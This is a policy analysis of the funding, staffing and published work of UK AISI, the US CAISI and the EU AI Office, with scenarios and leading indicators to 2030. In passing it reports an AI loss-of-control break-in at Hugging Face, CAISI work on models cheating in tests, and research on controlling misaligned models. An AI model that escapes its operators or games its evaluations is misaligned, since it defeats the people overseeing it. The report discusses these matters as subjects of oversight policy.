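techUK divides the AI money in the autumn 2026 Budget into more than £415 million for security, £140 million for "sovereign AI" (support for British AI companies) and more than £120 million for growth and adoption. The table splits the security money by use, adds £18 million for a chip design academy to the industry total, and uses techUK's more exact figure of £128 million for growth.

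| Use | Sum | Share of about £700 million |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £120 million | 17% |
| Defence against biological threats | £165 million | 24% |
| Cyber defence | £130 million | 19% |
| British AI and chip industry | £158 million | 23% |
| Adoption, local growth and economic research | £128 million | 18% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. techUK puts a scheme to buy research from British companies at £80 million, while HM Treasury puts it at £60 million. Using the lower figure would raise the security share from 59% to 61%.

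Some of the money serves more than one aim. The cyber defence programmes include a fund for British companies, and the research-buying scheme covers AI security as well as health care. HM Treasury also justified the security spending partly as a way to give investors confidence and encourage adoption. But a laboratory that detects a dangerous pathogen early would save lives even if ministers funded it to promote growth.

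The package also makes British AI spending look more focused on security than it is, because it covers only new money. The government already had a £500 million fund for British AI companies, about twice what UK AISI received in the 2025 Spending Review, and announced a £750 million supercomputer in June.

### Posts in Brussels

Of the AI Office's 145 staff, 38 (26%) work in the safety unit, 23% work in the regulation and compliance unit, and the rest work in other teams. The 26% is only a rough measure of attention to catastrophic risk, because the safety unit also deals with mass manipulation, which may not be catastrophic, and lawyers in the compliance unit would help with a case about a dangerous model.

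The Commission's proposed 38 extra posts could change the balance. The safety unit would have 76 of 183 staff (42%) if it got all of them, or 31% if it got half. The lower figure seems more realistic, because the Commission has said the posts are for enforcement, which also includes copyright and training data.

Two campaigners want the office to look beyond the risks in the news. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that it should not ignore biological risks and loss of control just because there had been no visible "warning shot". Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned in Dagens PS against spending all of the office's enforcement resources on cyber security and loss of control.

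### What the institutes publish

The table sorts about 15 CAISI items from roughly the past year by main subject, so a report on a Chinese model's hacking ability counts under foreign models. The items come from NIST's lists of news about the centre, its model assessments and its work with outside partners. UK AISI does not appear to publish a breakdown of its research by risk, so its column gives examples rather than totals.

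| Main subject | UK AISI: examples | CAISI: approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | Tests of Claude Mythos Preview and studies of token budgets | 0 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Some research, often requiring high security clearance | 1, on chemistry |
| Loss of control | Research on alignment and control | 2, on incidents and on cheating in tests |
| Foreign models | Kimi K3, with CAISI | 4 |
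| Other | Attacks on safeguards and corrupted training data | 8, on measurement, agents, procurement and research agreements |

The count misrepresents CAISI's testing. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but many of the results never became public. Findings about biological weapons are also more likely to stay secret than findings about how to calculate a margin of error. The table is therefore better evidence of what American officials will publish than of how testers spend their time.

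The American centre's published work has changed since 2024. Under its old name, it published two joint tests with its British counterpart, both of American models before release. The four model assessments it published in the past year were all of Chinese models. Two of them came out in July 2026, after officials had told the centre to stop publishing assessments, so the halt evidently allowed exceptions.

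### The evaluations of Chinese models

The four assessments measure different things, and only some of them concern catastrophic risk. In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI measured the model's skill at hacking and software engineering. It also found that the model was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English, Spanish and Arabic. A month after release, the model had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 over the same period. These counts are better evidence of which country is winning users than of catastrophic risk, although download counts can also show how far a dangerous model has spread.

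An evaluator that wanted to flatter American companies could exaggerate China's lag. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek itself claimed a gap of three to six months, according to *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, published by the American think tank CFR. CFR also cited estimates of roughly seven months for China as a whole. CAISI's figure is at the high end but does not look like propaganda.

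CAISI's next report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), was less reassuring for the US government. It described the model as probably the most capable open-weight AI at its release in June. Overall, the model matched an OpenAI model from six months earlier, and at hacking it matched an Anthropic model from only four months earlier. It may also have resisted some attacks better than other Chinese open-weight models (NIST, 2026).

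The GLM-5.2 assessment is clearly useful for managing catastrophic risk. NIST noted that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards. A government therefore needs to know what the model can do without safeguards, whichever country the model comes from.

Timing matters for the same reason. CAISI (2026) and UK AISI tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in July and published their findings while its developer, Moonshot AI, was still planning to release the weights. They found the model well below the latest leading models. If they had found it as capable as those models, governments might have had a few days to warn hospitals and power companies before anyone could download it.

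### DualChem

The clearest recent American work on weapons risk is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI. The questions cover knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses, such as how to synthesise a substance. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

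The models' judgement was more worrying than their accuracy. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a dangerous use. The researchers expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

DualChem is good evidence about priorities because the government chose chemistry as the subject. A score on written questions does not show that a beginner could make a weapon, though, since laboratory work can fail for many other reasons. The partnership began in February 2025 and continued through both American renamings. It took 20 months to produce its first benchmark, which is slow when developers release new models every few months.

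### Is "security" another name for competitiveness?

The suspicion is understandable in both countries. Kyle announced UK AISI's new name alongside an agreement with Anthropic to use AI in public services and help the economy grow. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) described UK AISI's partnership with defence scientists as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence. A government that wants to buy from a company, or attract its investment, may also hesitate to embarrass it.

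UK AISI's record does not fit this suspicion well. It has published weaknesses in models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies have used its findings to improve mostly American products. This work does little to help British competitors. Its research on controlling misaligned models has no obvious connection with Britain's share of the AI market.

The suspicion is better founded for CAISI, whose mandate openly includes American dominance of AI standards. One way to judge a test is to ask whether officials would care about the result if the model came from their own country. They should care just as much about the hacking ability of an American model, but would have less reason to worry if the model had few users. By this standard, CAISI works on both catastrophic risk and competitiveness, sometimes in the same assessment.

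### Does "security" leave out loss of control?

After the British renaming, the Ada Lovelace Institute said the government seemed to be "pivoting away from ‘safety’ towards ‘national security’", according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. Security agencies are used to looking for an enemy, such as a spy or a terrorist, but there may be no enemy in a loss-of-control case such as the one at Hugging Face.

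In Britain the institute has continued to study loss of control under its new name. In the United States the evidence is mixed. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 mandate mentions loss of control, and the June 2026 executive order selects models for federal attention by their hacking ability alone. But in November the centre published practices for responding to incidents during AI training and evaluation, according to NIST. These practices would apply directly to a case like the Hugging Face break-in.

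This work began before the break-in. In May, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) traced it to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which calls for preparation in case AI failures disrupt critical services. Officials can therefore address loss of control as part of incident response, even when they avoid the older language of AI safety. But advice on what to do after an agent escapes does not replace testing whether a model would try to escape, and CAISI has published little such testing.

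### Does competition create demand for testing?

A government mainly interested in competitiveness still needs some testing. CAISI can't measure how far a Chinese model lags without scores for American ones, so comparing them helps it maintain tests that work on both. It has also agreed to support the evaluation of AI products that federal agencies buy. NIST has set up a consortium on AI innovation and adoption, whose six task groups study measurement and evaluation.

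British ministers have made a similar connection. Kyle told Parliament in a written statement on the 2025 renaming that the country's plans for AI-led growth would be impossible unless it reduced the risks. Customers may avoid AI after a bad accident, as passengers avoid an airline after a crash.

A government that wants its own companies to win has good reason to find and publicise flaws in a rival's model, but less reason to publicise flaws in a domestic model and even less to delay that model's release. CAISI's public assessments fit this pattern, although it also tests American models privately and may persuade their developers to fix what it finds. Competition can therefore lead governments to fund testers and equipment that would also be useful against catastrophic risk, but it gives officials little incentive to act on a bad result for a domestic model.

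### Fraud, discrimination and consumer harm

Some critics object that a focus on catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Someone who loses a job because of a biased hiring tool gains nothing from a test of whether the underlying model can make a nerve agent. This objection is part of Amos Toh's complaint, reported by the Associated Press, about the Trump administration's security framing.

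The British renaming supports the objection on discrimination but not on fraud. Research on fraud gained support because the security minister's colleagues at the Home Office could use it. On bias, Kyle pointed instead to a government innovation competition and to his department's work on AI assurance. Burnham abolished that department in July 2026, so the arrangement now depends on whether its successor continues the work.

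Ministers chose to exclude bias from UK AISI's remit, and money can't be the main reason. Five researchers on £90,000 each would cost about £520,000 a year with pensions, less than 1% of the institute's £66 million budget.

There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. Employment, equality and consumer regulators already deal with discrimination and unfair selling, while few bodies outside government can test for weapons risks when the testing requires secret knowledge. A specialised institute may also do better work if ministers don't ask it to study every possible harm.

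But those regulators usually see only the finished product. If 50 recruitment companies built their tools on the same biased model, a regulator might investigate them one by one without ever examining the model itself. UK AISI already has the access and technical staff to examine such models, so it could at least test them and pass the results to the regulators.

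## How fast capacity could grow to 2030

The most ambitious proposals would quadruple the AI Office's safety staff and increase CAISI's budget tenfold. But governments have usually built up such bodies more slowly than planned, and the two bodies will probably still be well short of those targets in 2030 unless a severe incident makes governments willing to spend more.

### What the proposals add up to

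The table converts each proposal into the yearly growth needed to reach it in four years.

| Proposal | From | To | Increase | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think tanks' target for the AI Office | 38 safety staff | 160 | 4.2 times | 43% |
| H.R. 9363 for CAISI | $10 million | $20 million | 2 times | 19% |
| Obernolte's figure for CAISI | $10 million | $100 million | 10 times | 78% |
| October Budget for UK AISI, if spread over three years | £66 million | £106 million | 1.6 times | 13% |

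If the safety unit grew 43% a year, it would have about 54 people after one year, 78 after two, 112 after three and 160 after four. It would add 16 people in the first year and 48 in the fourth. If a tenth of the staff also left each year, the unit would need to hire about 59 people in the fourth year, more than it employs now.

The two institutes' budgets would rise in steps. UK AISI would get its whole increase at once, and its budget would then stay level. If the extra money runs for three financial years from April 2027, it will end in March 2030, and the budget could then fall back to £66 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million, CAISI could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

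### How fast the work is growing

AI capabilities are growing much faster than any of these budgets. One common measure is the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) puts the doubling time at 4.2 months, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts it at roughly four. At one doubling every four months, task length grows eightfold in a year, while a staff that grows by 43% a year takes about 23 months to double.

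New models also come out in quick succession. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and another model three weeks later, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*. UK AISI tested an average of about one model a month between its founding and March 2026.

The companies' revenue is growing too. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*) and had passed $40 billion by August 2026 (The Business Times, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*).

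Testing staff don't need to grow at any of these rates. Suppose the tasks a model can manage grow from two hours to 16 hours in a year. Each test run will use roughly eight times as many tokens, so a $10 run will cost about $80 at the same prices. But testers design a test once and run it on many models. If a longer test takes twice as long to design, the institute needs twice as many designers, so its computing budget has to grow faster than its payroll.

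The comparison with task length misleads in other ways. METR, which created the best-known measure of task length, considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview reached that level in spring 2026. Most of the tasks involve software, so a longer time does not show that a model has become more dangerous in biology. Extending the trend far enough also gives absurd results. Four more years of doubling every four months would multiply 16 hours by 4,096, to more than 30 years of one person's work.

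Revenue is a worse guide to workload because a model with twice as many customers is no harder to test, although its failure would affect more people. The number of important releases is probably the best of the three measures, since each release needs at least some testing of its own.

### Why capacity could grow quickly

Incidents give politicians a reason to act. On 22 July, the day after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, Jay Obernolte told a House hearing that the incident "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission", FedScoop reported. The British government announced an extra £120 million for UK AISI two days after governments and companies shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The Straits Times linked the money to public concern about such incidents. Ministers had probably planned most of the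 package earlier, but the shutdown made it easier to defend.

Governments also see AI as strategically important. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios called writing CAISI into law an "important part of the larger AI agenda", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. He argued that good standards would help AI spread through many industries. On that view, a larger CAISI might write more standards and do less testing.

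CAISI has support in both American parties. Obernolte, a Republican, has argued that the work needs continuity and that it is unhealthy for each new administration to create a new agency. He is right that a permanent centre could keep experienced testers through an election. OpenAI has also lobbied for a stronger CAISI, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for mandatory outside testing. Their support removes the most obvious opponents for now, but the companies could turn against testing if it delays one of their products.

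Finland and Norway are leading an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries have signed it, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Such a body would also need technical staff and might recruit some of them from the national institutes.

### Why it could grow slowly

Budget rules are the most predictable obstacle. On the same day as Obernolte's remarks, the U.S. House passed the *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*, a stopgap bill to carry fiscal 2026 funding into the next year. A programme can therefore have support in Congress and still face a flat budget.

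Governments and the European Parliament are now negotiating the EU's seven-year budget for 2028 to 2034. In November, 59 entrepreneurs and scientists asked for a large share of it to go to AI. They warned that anything left out of the current talks would not exist before 2035, according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026). This warning is too pessimistic for the AI Office's salaries, because the Commission can move a few dozen posts between departments, but it is more realistic for a large testing laboratory with its own computers.

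The same letter shows how competitiveness can push in the other direction. Its signatories want money for European companies, computing and research institutes, as well as binding cuts to red tape. According to Uuk's summary, The New York Times reported that fears about competitiveness had slowed the AI Act, and that limits on staff and budgets had hampered enforcement. European leaders had not decided whether to regulate more, partly because other countries might not follow.

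Low pay slows growth even when money is available, as Kratsios acknowledged at the July hearing. A change of government can also undo progress, as the dismissal of AI specialists in 2025 showed. The public may also lose interest before a legislature passes anything.

### Long lulls and short bursts

Bullock's view of policy allows for both fast and slow growth. He described "punctuated equilibria", long periods of little change broken by short bursts of rapid change, and credited the idea to Caleb Watney of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that is also Transformer's main funder. Bullock said in July 2026 that nothing might happen for a while, until AI became more capable and something frightened or hurt people. Transformer suggested that Washington might be in one of its last lulls before acting.

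Events since then support Bullock only partly. Britain announced more money for UK AISI about three months after OpenAI's disclosure. The American government created new coordinating groups but had not increased CAISI's appropriation by early December. One likely reason is that British ministers had a budget due in October and a majority to pass it, while American officials needed Congress. A scare probably increases capacity more when officials who control money are already about to make a spending decision.

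Average growth rates are misleading when growth comes in bursts. If CAISI's appropriation stayed at $10 million from fiscal 2026 through fiscal 2028 and jumped to $100 million in fiscal 2029, it would have grown by an average of 115% a year, but all of that growth would have come in the last year, and a forecaster in 2028 would have seen none.

The theory's weakness is that it fits almost any outcome. Five quiet years would count as a lull and a sudden law as a burst, so the theory can't be used to predict when the next burst will come. It is more useful as a warning against extrapolating a flat or steep trend too far.

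### How earlier plans turned out

Officials' own plans are the easiest forecasts to check. In May 2024 the Commission said its AI Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). That December, Voss, the member of the European Parliament, counted about 85, with only about 30 of them working on the AI Act. Henna Virkkunen finally confirmed more than 140 in a reply to Parliament in June 2026.

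| Plan or prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI Office: more than 140 staff in June 2024 | About 85 in December 2024; more than 140 by June 2026 |
| AI Office: 35 more recruits by the end of 2025, for at least 160 staff | 145 staff in July 2026 |
| Japan's cabinet: double the institute's staff immediately (December 2025) | About 30 staff in March 2026, some part-time |
| Obernolte: his bill for a national AI research resource would advance in 2025 | Still in committee in January 2026 |
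| President Trump: cut the National Science Foundation by 57% in fiscal 2026 | Congress cut it by nearly 4% |

The last figures come from MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. These are only five cases, and none involves the burst of spending that Bullock expects. Still, they suggest that planned increases tend to come late and that Congress softens proposed cuts. The AI Office took up to two years longer than planned to reach 140 people.

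The AI Office's record also makes the target of 160 safety staff look difficult but not impossible. The whole office grew from about 85 people in December 2024 to 145 in July 2026, or roughly 40% a year. It grew at less than half that rate over the last ten months, so the early growth rate was high in large part because the office started small.

In September 2026, AI Founders predicted that enforcement would become systematic once the team reached even half of the 160 people the think tanks want, and suggested a timeframe of three to five years. That prediction is still open. If the safety unit gets half of the 38 proposed posts, it will have 57 people, 23 short of the 80 in the prediction.

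### Four paths to 2030

The figures below are rough estimates for the middle of each year. They count technical staff at UK AISI, all staff at CAISI and the two enforcement units of the AI Office. The record is too short to give each path a percentage, but steady growth looks most likely in Britain and the EU. In the United States, a mixture of slow growth and absorption into security agencies looks about as likely as steady growth.

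| Path | UK AISI, 2028 / 2030 | CAISI, 2028 / 2030 | AI Office, 2028 / 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest figures (2026) | More than 100 | About 60 | 72 |
| Steady growth | 150 / 200 | 75 / 115 | 110 / 140 |
| Jump after a severe incident in 2027 | 180 / 300 | 100 / 250 | 120 / 200 |
| Absorption into security agencies | 150 / 200 | 40 / 20 | 110 / 140 |
| Retrenchment | 90 / 70 | 45 / 30 | 70 / 60 |

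#### Steady growth

This path can start with ordinary budgets. In it, UK AISI spends its October funding and adds about 25 technical staff a year, somewhat faster than its minimum recent pace. The AI Office fills its 38 proposed posts by 2028 and then adds about 15 people a year. Congress gives CAISI $20 million in fiscal 2028 and reaches the president's figure of $28 million by fiscal 2030, and CAISI spends half of each increase on salaries averaging $160,000.

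New staff would probably start useful work one to two years after the decision to fund them. Britain can be quicker, as it was when UK AISI began hiring. UK AISI's starting budget was also more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Transformer.

By 2030 all three bodies could test more models than they can now. They would still have to choose which releases to examine closely, and UK AISI would still depend on developers for access unless Parliament passed a law requiring it.

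#### A jump after a severe incident

The trigger would have to be worse than the break-in at Hugging Face, after which Congress did not raise CAISI's appropriation. An AI-assisted attack that killed people or disabled hospitals for weeks might be enough, especially if investigators could quickly show that AI had made it possible. If the cause stayed in doubt, as with the November failures at American banks and airlines, politicians could argue about the cause instead of acting.

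Britain might announce money within three months and have new staff working within about a year. The United States would need one to two years, because Congress would have to approve the money before CAISI could recruit. The EU would probably take about two years. Governments could lend staff from other agencies at once, but those agencies would then be short of staff.

If Congress gave CAISI $100 million and half went to salaries, CAISI could employ about 310 people. The estimate of 250 staff in 2030 is lower because it allows for unfilled posts. The AI Office's 200 staff would include the 160 safety staff that the think tanks want. Britain and the United States would also be most likely to make testing compulsory after a severe incident, and compulsory testing might matter more than the extra staff.

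If all three bodies tried to triple their staff at once, they would compete for the same few hundred experienced people, and many recruits would need training from testers already busy with the emergency.

#### Absorption into security agencies

This path could begin with a presidential order or with a law that moves CAISI. H.R. 9363 calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST, and some lawmakers have considered putting it in the Energy, State or War Department, according to Transformer. The administration could also leave CAISI where it is and move its best people.

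Reassigned testers could start within weeks, while new recruits might wait many months for clearance. The estimate assumes that security agencies take a third of CAISI's staff by 2028 and two thirds by 2030. Total American capacity could rise at the same time, but outsiders might not be able to see it.

Money is already moving towards some security work. The Commerce bureau that handles export controls would get $414.2 million in fiscal 2027, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, up from the $235 million the committee reported for fiscal 2026. The proposed increase is nearly 18 times CAISI's appropriation, though most of it would probably pay for controls on chips and other technology rather than for testing models.

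Security agencies can shrink too. Maui Now's *Case votes against DHS spending bill, cites cuts to cybersecurity* (2026) reports that a House spending bill would cut CISA, the cyber defence agency, by roughly 10%. So a tester who moves from a small civilian centre to a security agency does not necessarily get a more secure job.

Britain and the EU are less likely to follow this path. UK AISI has published a good deal of its work despite its close ties to the intelligence services. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. The AI Office's new powers do not require it to become a separate agency, according to a Council of the EU document, and it will remain part of the Commission. The table therefore uses the same British and European figures as for steady growth.

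#### Retrenchment

A recession, a new government, or several years without a serious incident could start a decline in capacity. The president's fiscal 2027 request would cut funding for American science agencies by 31.3%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. Congress rejected much of the previous year's request and seems likely to do so again.

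The US spending deal for fiscal 2026 bars agencies from cutting more than 5% of a programme's staff or funding without congressional approval, MeriTalk reported. For a programme the size of CAISI, 5% of staff is three people. But Congress would have to renew the rule for later years, and the rule doesn't stop testers from resigning.

Cuts can take effect faster than growth, as they did in 2025. The AI Office could let one-year contracts lapse, and CAISI will lose about a third of this year's funding when its loan runs out unless Congress replaces the money. The estimates assume CAISI's staff fall by half by 2030, the AI Office loses about a sixth of its enforcement staff, and UK AISI loses about a third of its technical staff after ministers decline to renew the October money.

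A body that shrank this far might keep its name, website and agreements with developers, but it would have lost many of the people who knew how to run the tests. Rebuilding the team could take longer than restoring the budget.

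## Signs that capacity will grow or shrink

A leading indicator of oversight capacity is useful if it changes early, is publicly available, is hard for officials to fake, and has tracked capacity in the past. No single indicator does well on all four. A bill can be introduced years before an agency hires anyone under it, but most bills fail. Testers on the payroll are hard to fake, but they appear in annual reports only after capacity has grown.

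### Eleven indicators

The table starts with the signs that change earliest. The delays are rough estimates because the record covers only three years. System cards are the safety documents that developers publish with new models.

| Indicator | What it measures | Usual delay before capacity changes | Where to look | Latest value, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills introduced | Legislators' interest | Two years or more, often never | Congress and parliament websites | H.R. 9363, the bill on CAISI, has passed one committee |
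| Budget requests | What the executive wants | About two years | President's budget, Commission's draft budget | $28 million for CAISI; 38 more AI Office posts |
| Appropriations | Money a body can spend | One to two years | Budget laws and the statements published with them | $10 million for CAISI; £66 million a year for UK AISI, plus £120 million |
| Legal status | Powers and protection from abolition | Months to two years | Statutes and executive orders | The AI Office has powers; UK AISI and CAISI have none |
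| Leadership vacancies | Ability to make decisions and recruit | Six months to a year | Official websites, news reports | CAISI has no permanent director |
| Job notices | Planned hiring | Six to 18 months | Government recruitment sites | About 40 AI Office contract posts for 2027 |
| Filled technical posts | People who can test models | Up to six months | Annual reports, answers to parliaments | More than 100 at UK AISI |
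| Reserved compute | Computing time that testers control | None if the machine is running, years if it is not | Government computing plans | A dedicated track for UK AISI, size unpublished |
| Testers named in system cards | Access to models and useful findings | None: it follows the testing | Developers' websites | UK AISI in mid-2026 cards, CAISI absent |
| Published evaluations | Completed work that officials will release | None: it follows the testing | Institutes' websites | CAISI's last two model assessments came out in July |
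| Formal enforcement steps | Use of legal powers | None: it follows the casework | Commission announcements, law firms | Requests for information since August; no announced fine |

System cards, evaluations and enforcement steps are lagging indicators of capacity, but they are still worth tracking because they show whether a government is using its staff and powers.

### Bills and budgets

A count of bills can be a misleading sign of future capacity, because Congress can give an agency more work while cutting its funding. On the day the House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363, it also approved five bills that would give other work to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. According to Roll Call, that work includes tracking flaws in AI systems and improving measurement of data centres' energy and water use. A month earlier, the House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would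 cut NIST's research money by $119 million.

Budget requests are not much safer, as Congress showed when it rejected most of the cuts to science agencies requested for fiscal 2026.

Appropriations are the best early indicator, but their exact wording matters. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation reported NIST's fiscal 2026 funding for AI research as "up to $55 million", when that sum was a minimum.

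Budget totals can mislead too. Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026) puts NIST's budget under the House bill at around $1 billion, a cut of $160 million, or about 14%. NIST received $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, but that total includes local projects chosen by members of Congress, which Hill Heat's comparison probably leaves out. Comparing the two totals directly would make the cut look like nearly half.

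### Legal status and leaders

A body can last for years on a weak legal basis, as CAISI has, or have strong powers and not use them. Presidential decisions also come with little warning. On 21 May 2026, Trump declined to sign an order on pre-release access to models, then signed one 12 days later, according to Fortune (2026). A forecaster who checked CAISI's position every three months could have missed the whole dispute.

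A vacant director's post can delay decisions, but it is a poor predictor of headcount. The AI Office grew by nearly half in less than a year while its safety unit had no permanent head. A new appointment can be equally misleading, since the White House removed one CAISI director after four days.

### Job notices, staff and computers

An institute that advertises ten posts may only be replacing ten people who left. Officials can also cancel a recruitment round, and the Commission reserved the right to do so for its 2027 posts. Still, a job notice states the pay, the clearance required and the kind of work, which a headcount omits.

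The number of filled technical posts is the best measure of staff, provided the forecaster uses the same definition every time. UK AISI's figure of more than 100 covers only technical staff, while the estimate of 60 for CAISI covers all staff.

Governments can also stop publishing this information. The Pentagon cut the list of leaders on its AI office's website, Vincent reported, so an outsider can no longer tell whether a post is empty or just unlisted.

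For compute, the useful number is the chip-hours that testers control, not the price or speed of a machine they share.

### System cards, evaluations and enforcement

Being named as a tester in a developer's system card is probably the hardest indicator for a government to fake, because the developer writes the card. Transformer used this indicator in July to compare UK AISI with CAISI. But developers choose what to list and may have to leave out classified findings. A tester may also be missing because it lost access, as UK AISI did with Claude Mythos 5.1, rather than because its work got worse.

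The number of published evaluations can also be a misleading sign of capacity. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments, but it kept testing, so a count of its reports would have greatly exaggerated the decline in its work.

The AI Office's requests for information are weaker evidence of capacity than a contested case, which is harder to carry out. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". Four months without an announced evaluation or fine prove little, but a forecaster should start to worry if the office has opened no formal case by the end of 2027.

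### Common mistakes

Even specialist reporters sometimes describe an authorisation as funding. In July FedScoop wrote that H.R. 9363 "provides $20 million for CAISI each year", though the bill would only authorise that sum rather than appropriate it.

People also count proposed posts as staff, as some early reports did with the AI Office's 38 extra posts.

Governments announce new names and committees so prominently that these are easy to mistake for new capacity. The annual defence policy law for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. Its members include the deputy secretary of defence and the second-ranking officers of several armed services, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*. These officials already had other jobs, as did the leaders of the Super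 Intelligence Force.

Overlapping budget lines cause double counting. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £154 million to strengthen British cyber defences, as well as £70 million for a vulnerability centre and £60 million for a cyber shield. The £154 million probably includes both programmes, because counting it separately would exceed techUK's £415 million total for AI security. If so, adding all three figures would count £130 million twice.

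A careful analyst would report that CAISI has an appropriation of $10 million, that the AI Office's enforcement teams had 72 people at the last count, and that there is no evidence of additional testers at the Pentagon. The first three mistakes would lead an analyst to report instead that CAISI's budget had doubled to $20 million, that the enforcement teams had grown to 110 people, and that the Pentagon had gained a new AI body.

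### What the indicators would have predicted

The table applies the indicators to information that was public at the end of January 2025 and January 2026. All signs, including promises and announced posts, are taken at face value to test which kinds were reliable.

| Date and place | Signs at the time | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, UK | £100 million granted in 2023; a promised AI law | Continued funding; new legal powers | £240 million in June 2025; no new powers |
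| January 2025, US | $10 million appropriation; the founding order revoked | Flat funding; closure | Flat funding; the centre stayed open under a new name |
| January 2025, EU | Dates in the AI Act; no head of the safety unit | Rules for general-purpose models from August 2025; slow hiring | Rules applied on time; staff grew from about 85 to more than 125 by autumn |
| January 2026, UK | £240 million settlement; no government bill; early access to models | Growth; no new powers; continued access | More than 100 technical staff and another £120 million; no new powers; no early access to Mythos 5.1 |
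| January 2026, US | Appropriation of up to $10 million; published model assessments | Flat funding; continued publication | Flat appropriation, plus a loan; most assessments withheld from June |
| January 2026, EU | Enforcement date in the AI Act; 35 recruits promised for 2025 | Full powers from 2 August 2026; at least 160 staff | Powers on time; 145 staff in July |

Seven of the 13 predictions came true, and all seven were based on existing law or money already granted. The six failures came from a promised bill, a revoked order, an empty post, an announced hiring round, and two voluntary practices, sharing models and publishing results.

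A forecast of no change would have been right about American funding and Britain's lack of legal powers, but it would have missed the growth in London and Brussels and the EU's new powers. The indicators therefore improved on that forecast, mostly because they included budgets and dates written into law.

This is a lenient test, because anyone who chooses indicators in December 2026 already knows which ones worked. The cases also overlap, because the same three bodies appear twice. But the pattern is plausible, because the size of an oversight body depends on budgets and hiring, which change slowly and leave a public record. Its access to models and freedom to publish can change within days if a developer or the White House so decides, and nothing visible in January 2026 gave warning of either change. A forecast should therefore allow for much more uncertainty about access and independence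 than about staff.

### Signs of what the capacity is for

The risks a body tests for are the most direct evidence of its aim. All of CAISI's model assessments from the past year covered Chinese models, so a public assessment of an American one would suggest that CAISI was giving more weight to catastrophic risk. In Britain, a warning sign would be UK AISI dropping loss of control from its research areas. This indicator is limited because some testing is secret, particularly for biological weapons.

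It is easier to check whether officials publish the results. If CAISI resumes regular publication but releases only unflattering results about foreign models, competitiveness will be the more likely motive. Publishing weaknesses in American models too, after their developers have had time to fix them, would be good evidence that safety is also a motive.

The department a body answers to is a weaker sign. CAISI's closer ties to the White House could bring it influence or political pressure. UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 with no visible change in what it tests.

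Budget documents sometimes state an aim. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft statement for fiscal 2027 presents NIST's AI research as a way "to enhance American competitiveness". But the same sentence also covers weather research and two other science agencies, so it is weak evidence about CAISI.

### Dates to watch

The first sign is American funding. Congress had passed no regular spending bill for fiscal 2027 when the fiscal year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), which cites the Congressional Research Service. A stopgap law signed on 2 September runs until 11 December.

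A full budget by that date looks unlikely. The Vanguard USA's *Aerospace Corp. tallies $42.6B in US civil space spending* (2026) reported that only three of the 12 bills had passed the House at the end of October. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five drafts on 12 November. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reports that the White House is preparing for another stopgap and has asked for exceptions to the usual flat funding, including for munitions and the Golden Dome missile defence programme. An exception for CAISI would be the quickest way for Congress to give it more money.

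| Date | Event | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2026 | US stopgap funding ends | A sum for CAISI above $10 million, or an exception for it in the next stopgap |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | The new office's headcount and its first draft rules |
| 1 January 2027 | The EU's 2027 budget year begins | Confirmation of the 38 AI Office posts, then actual starting dates |
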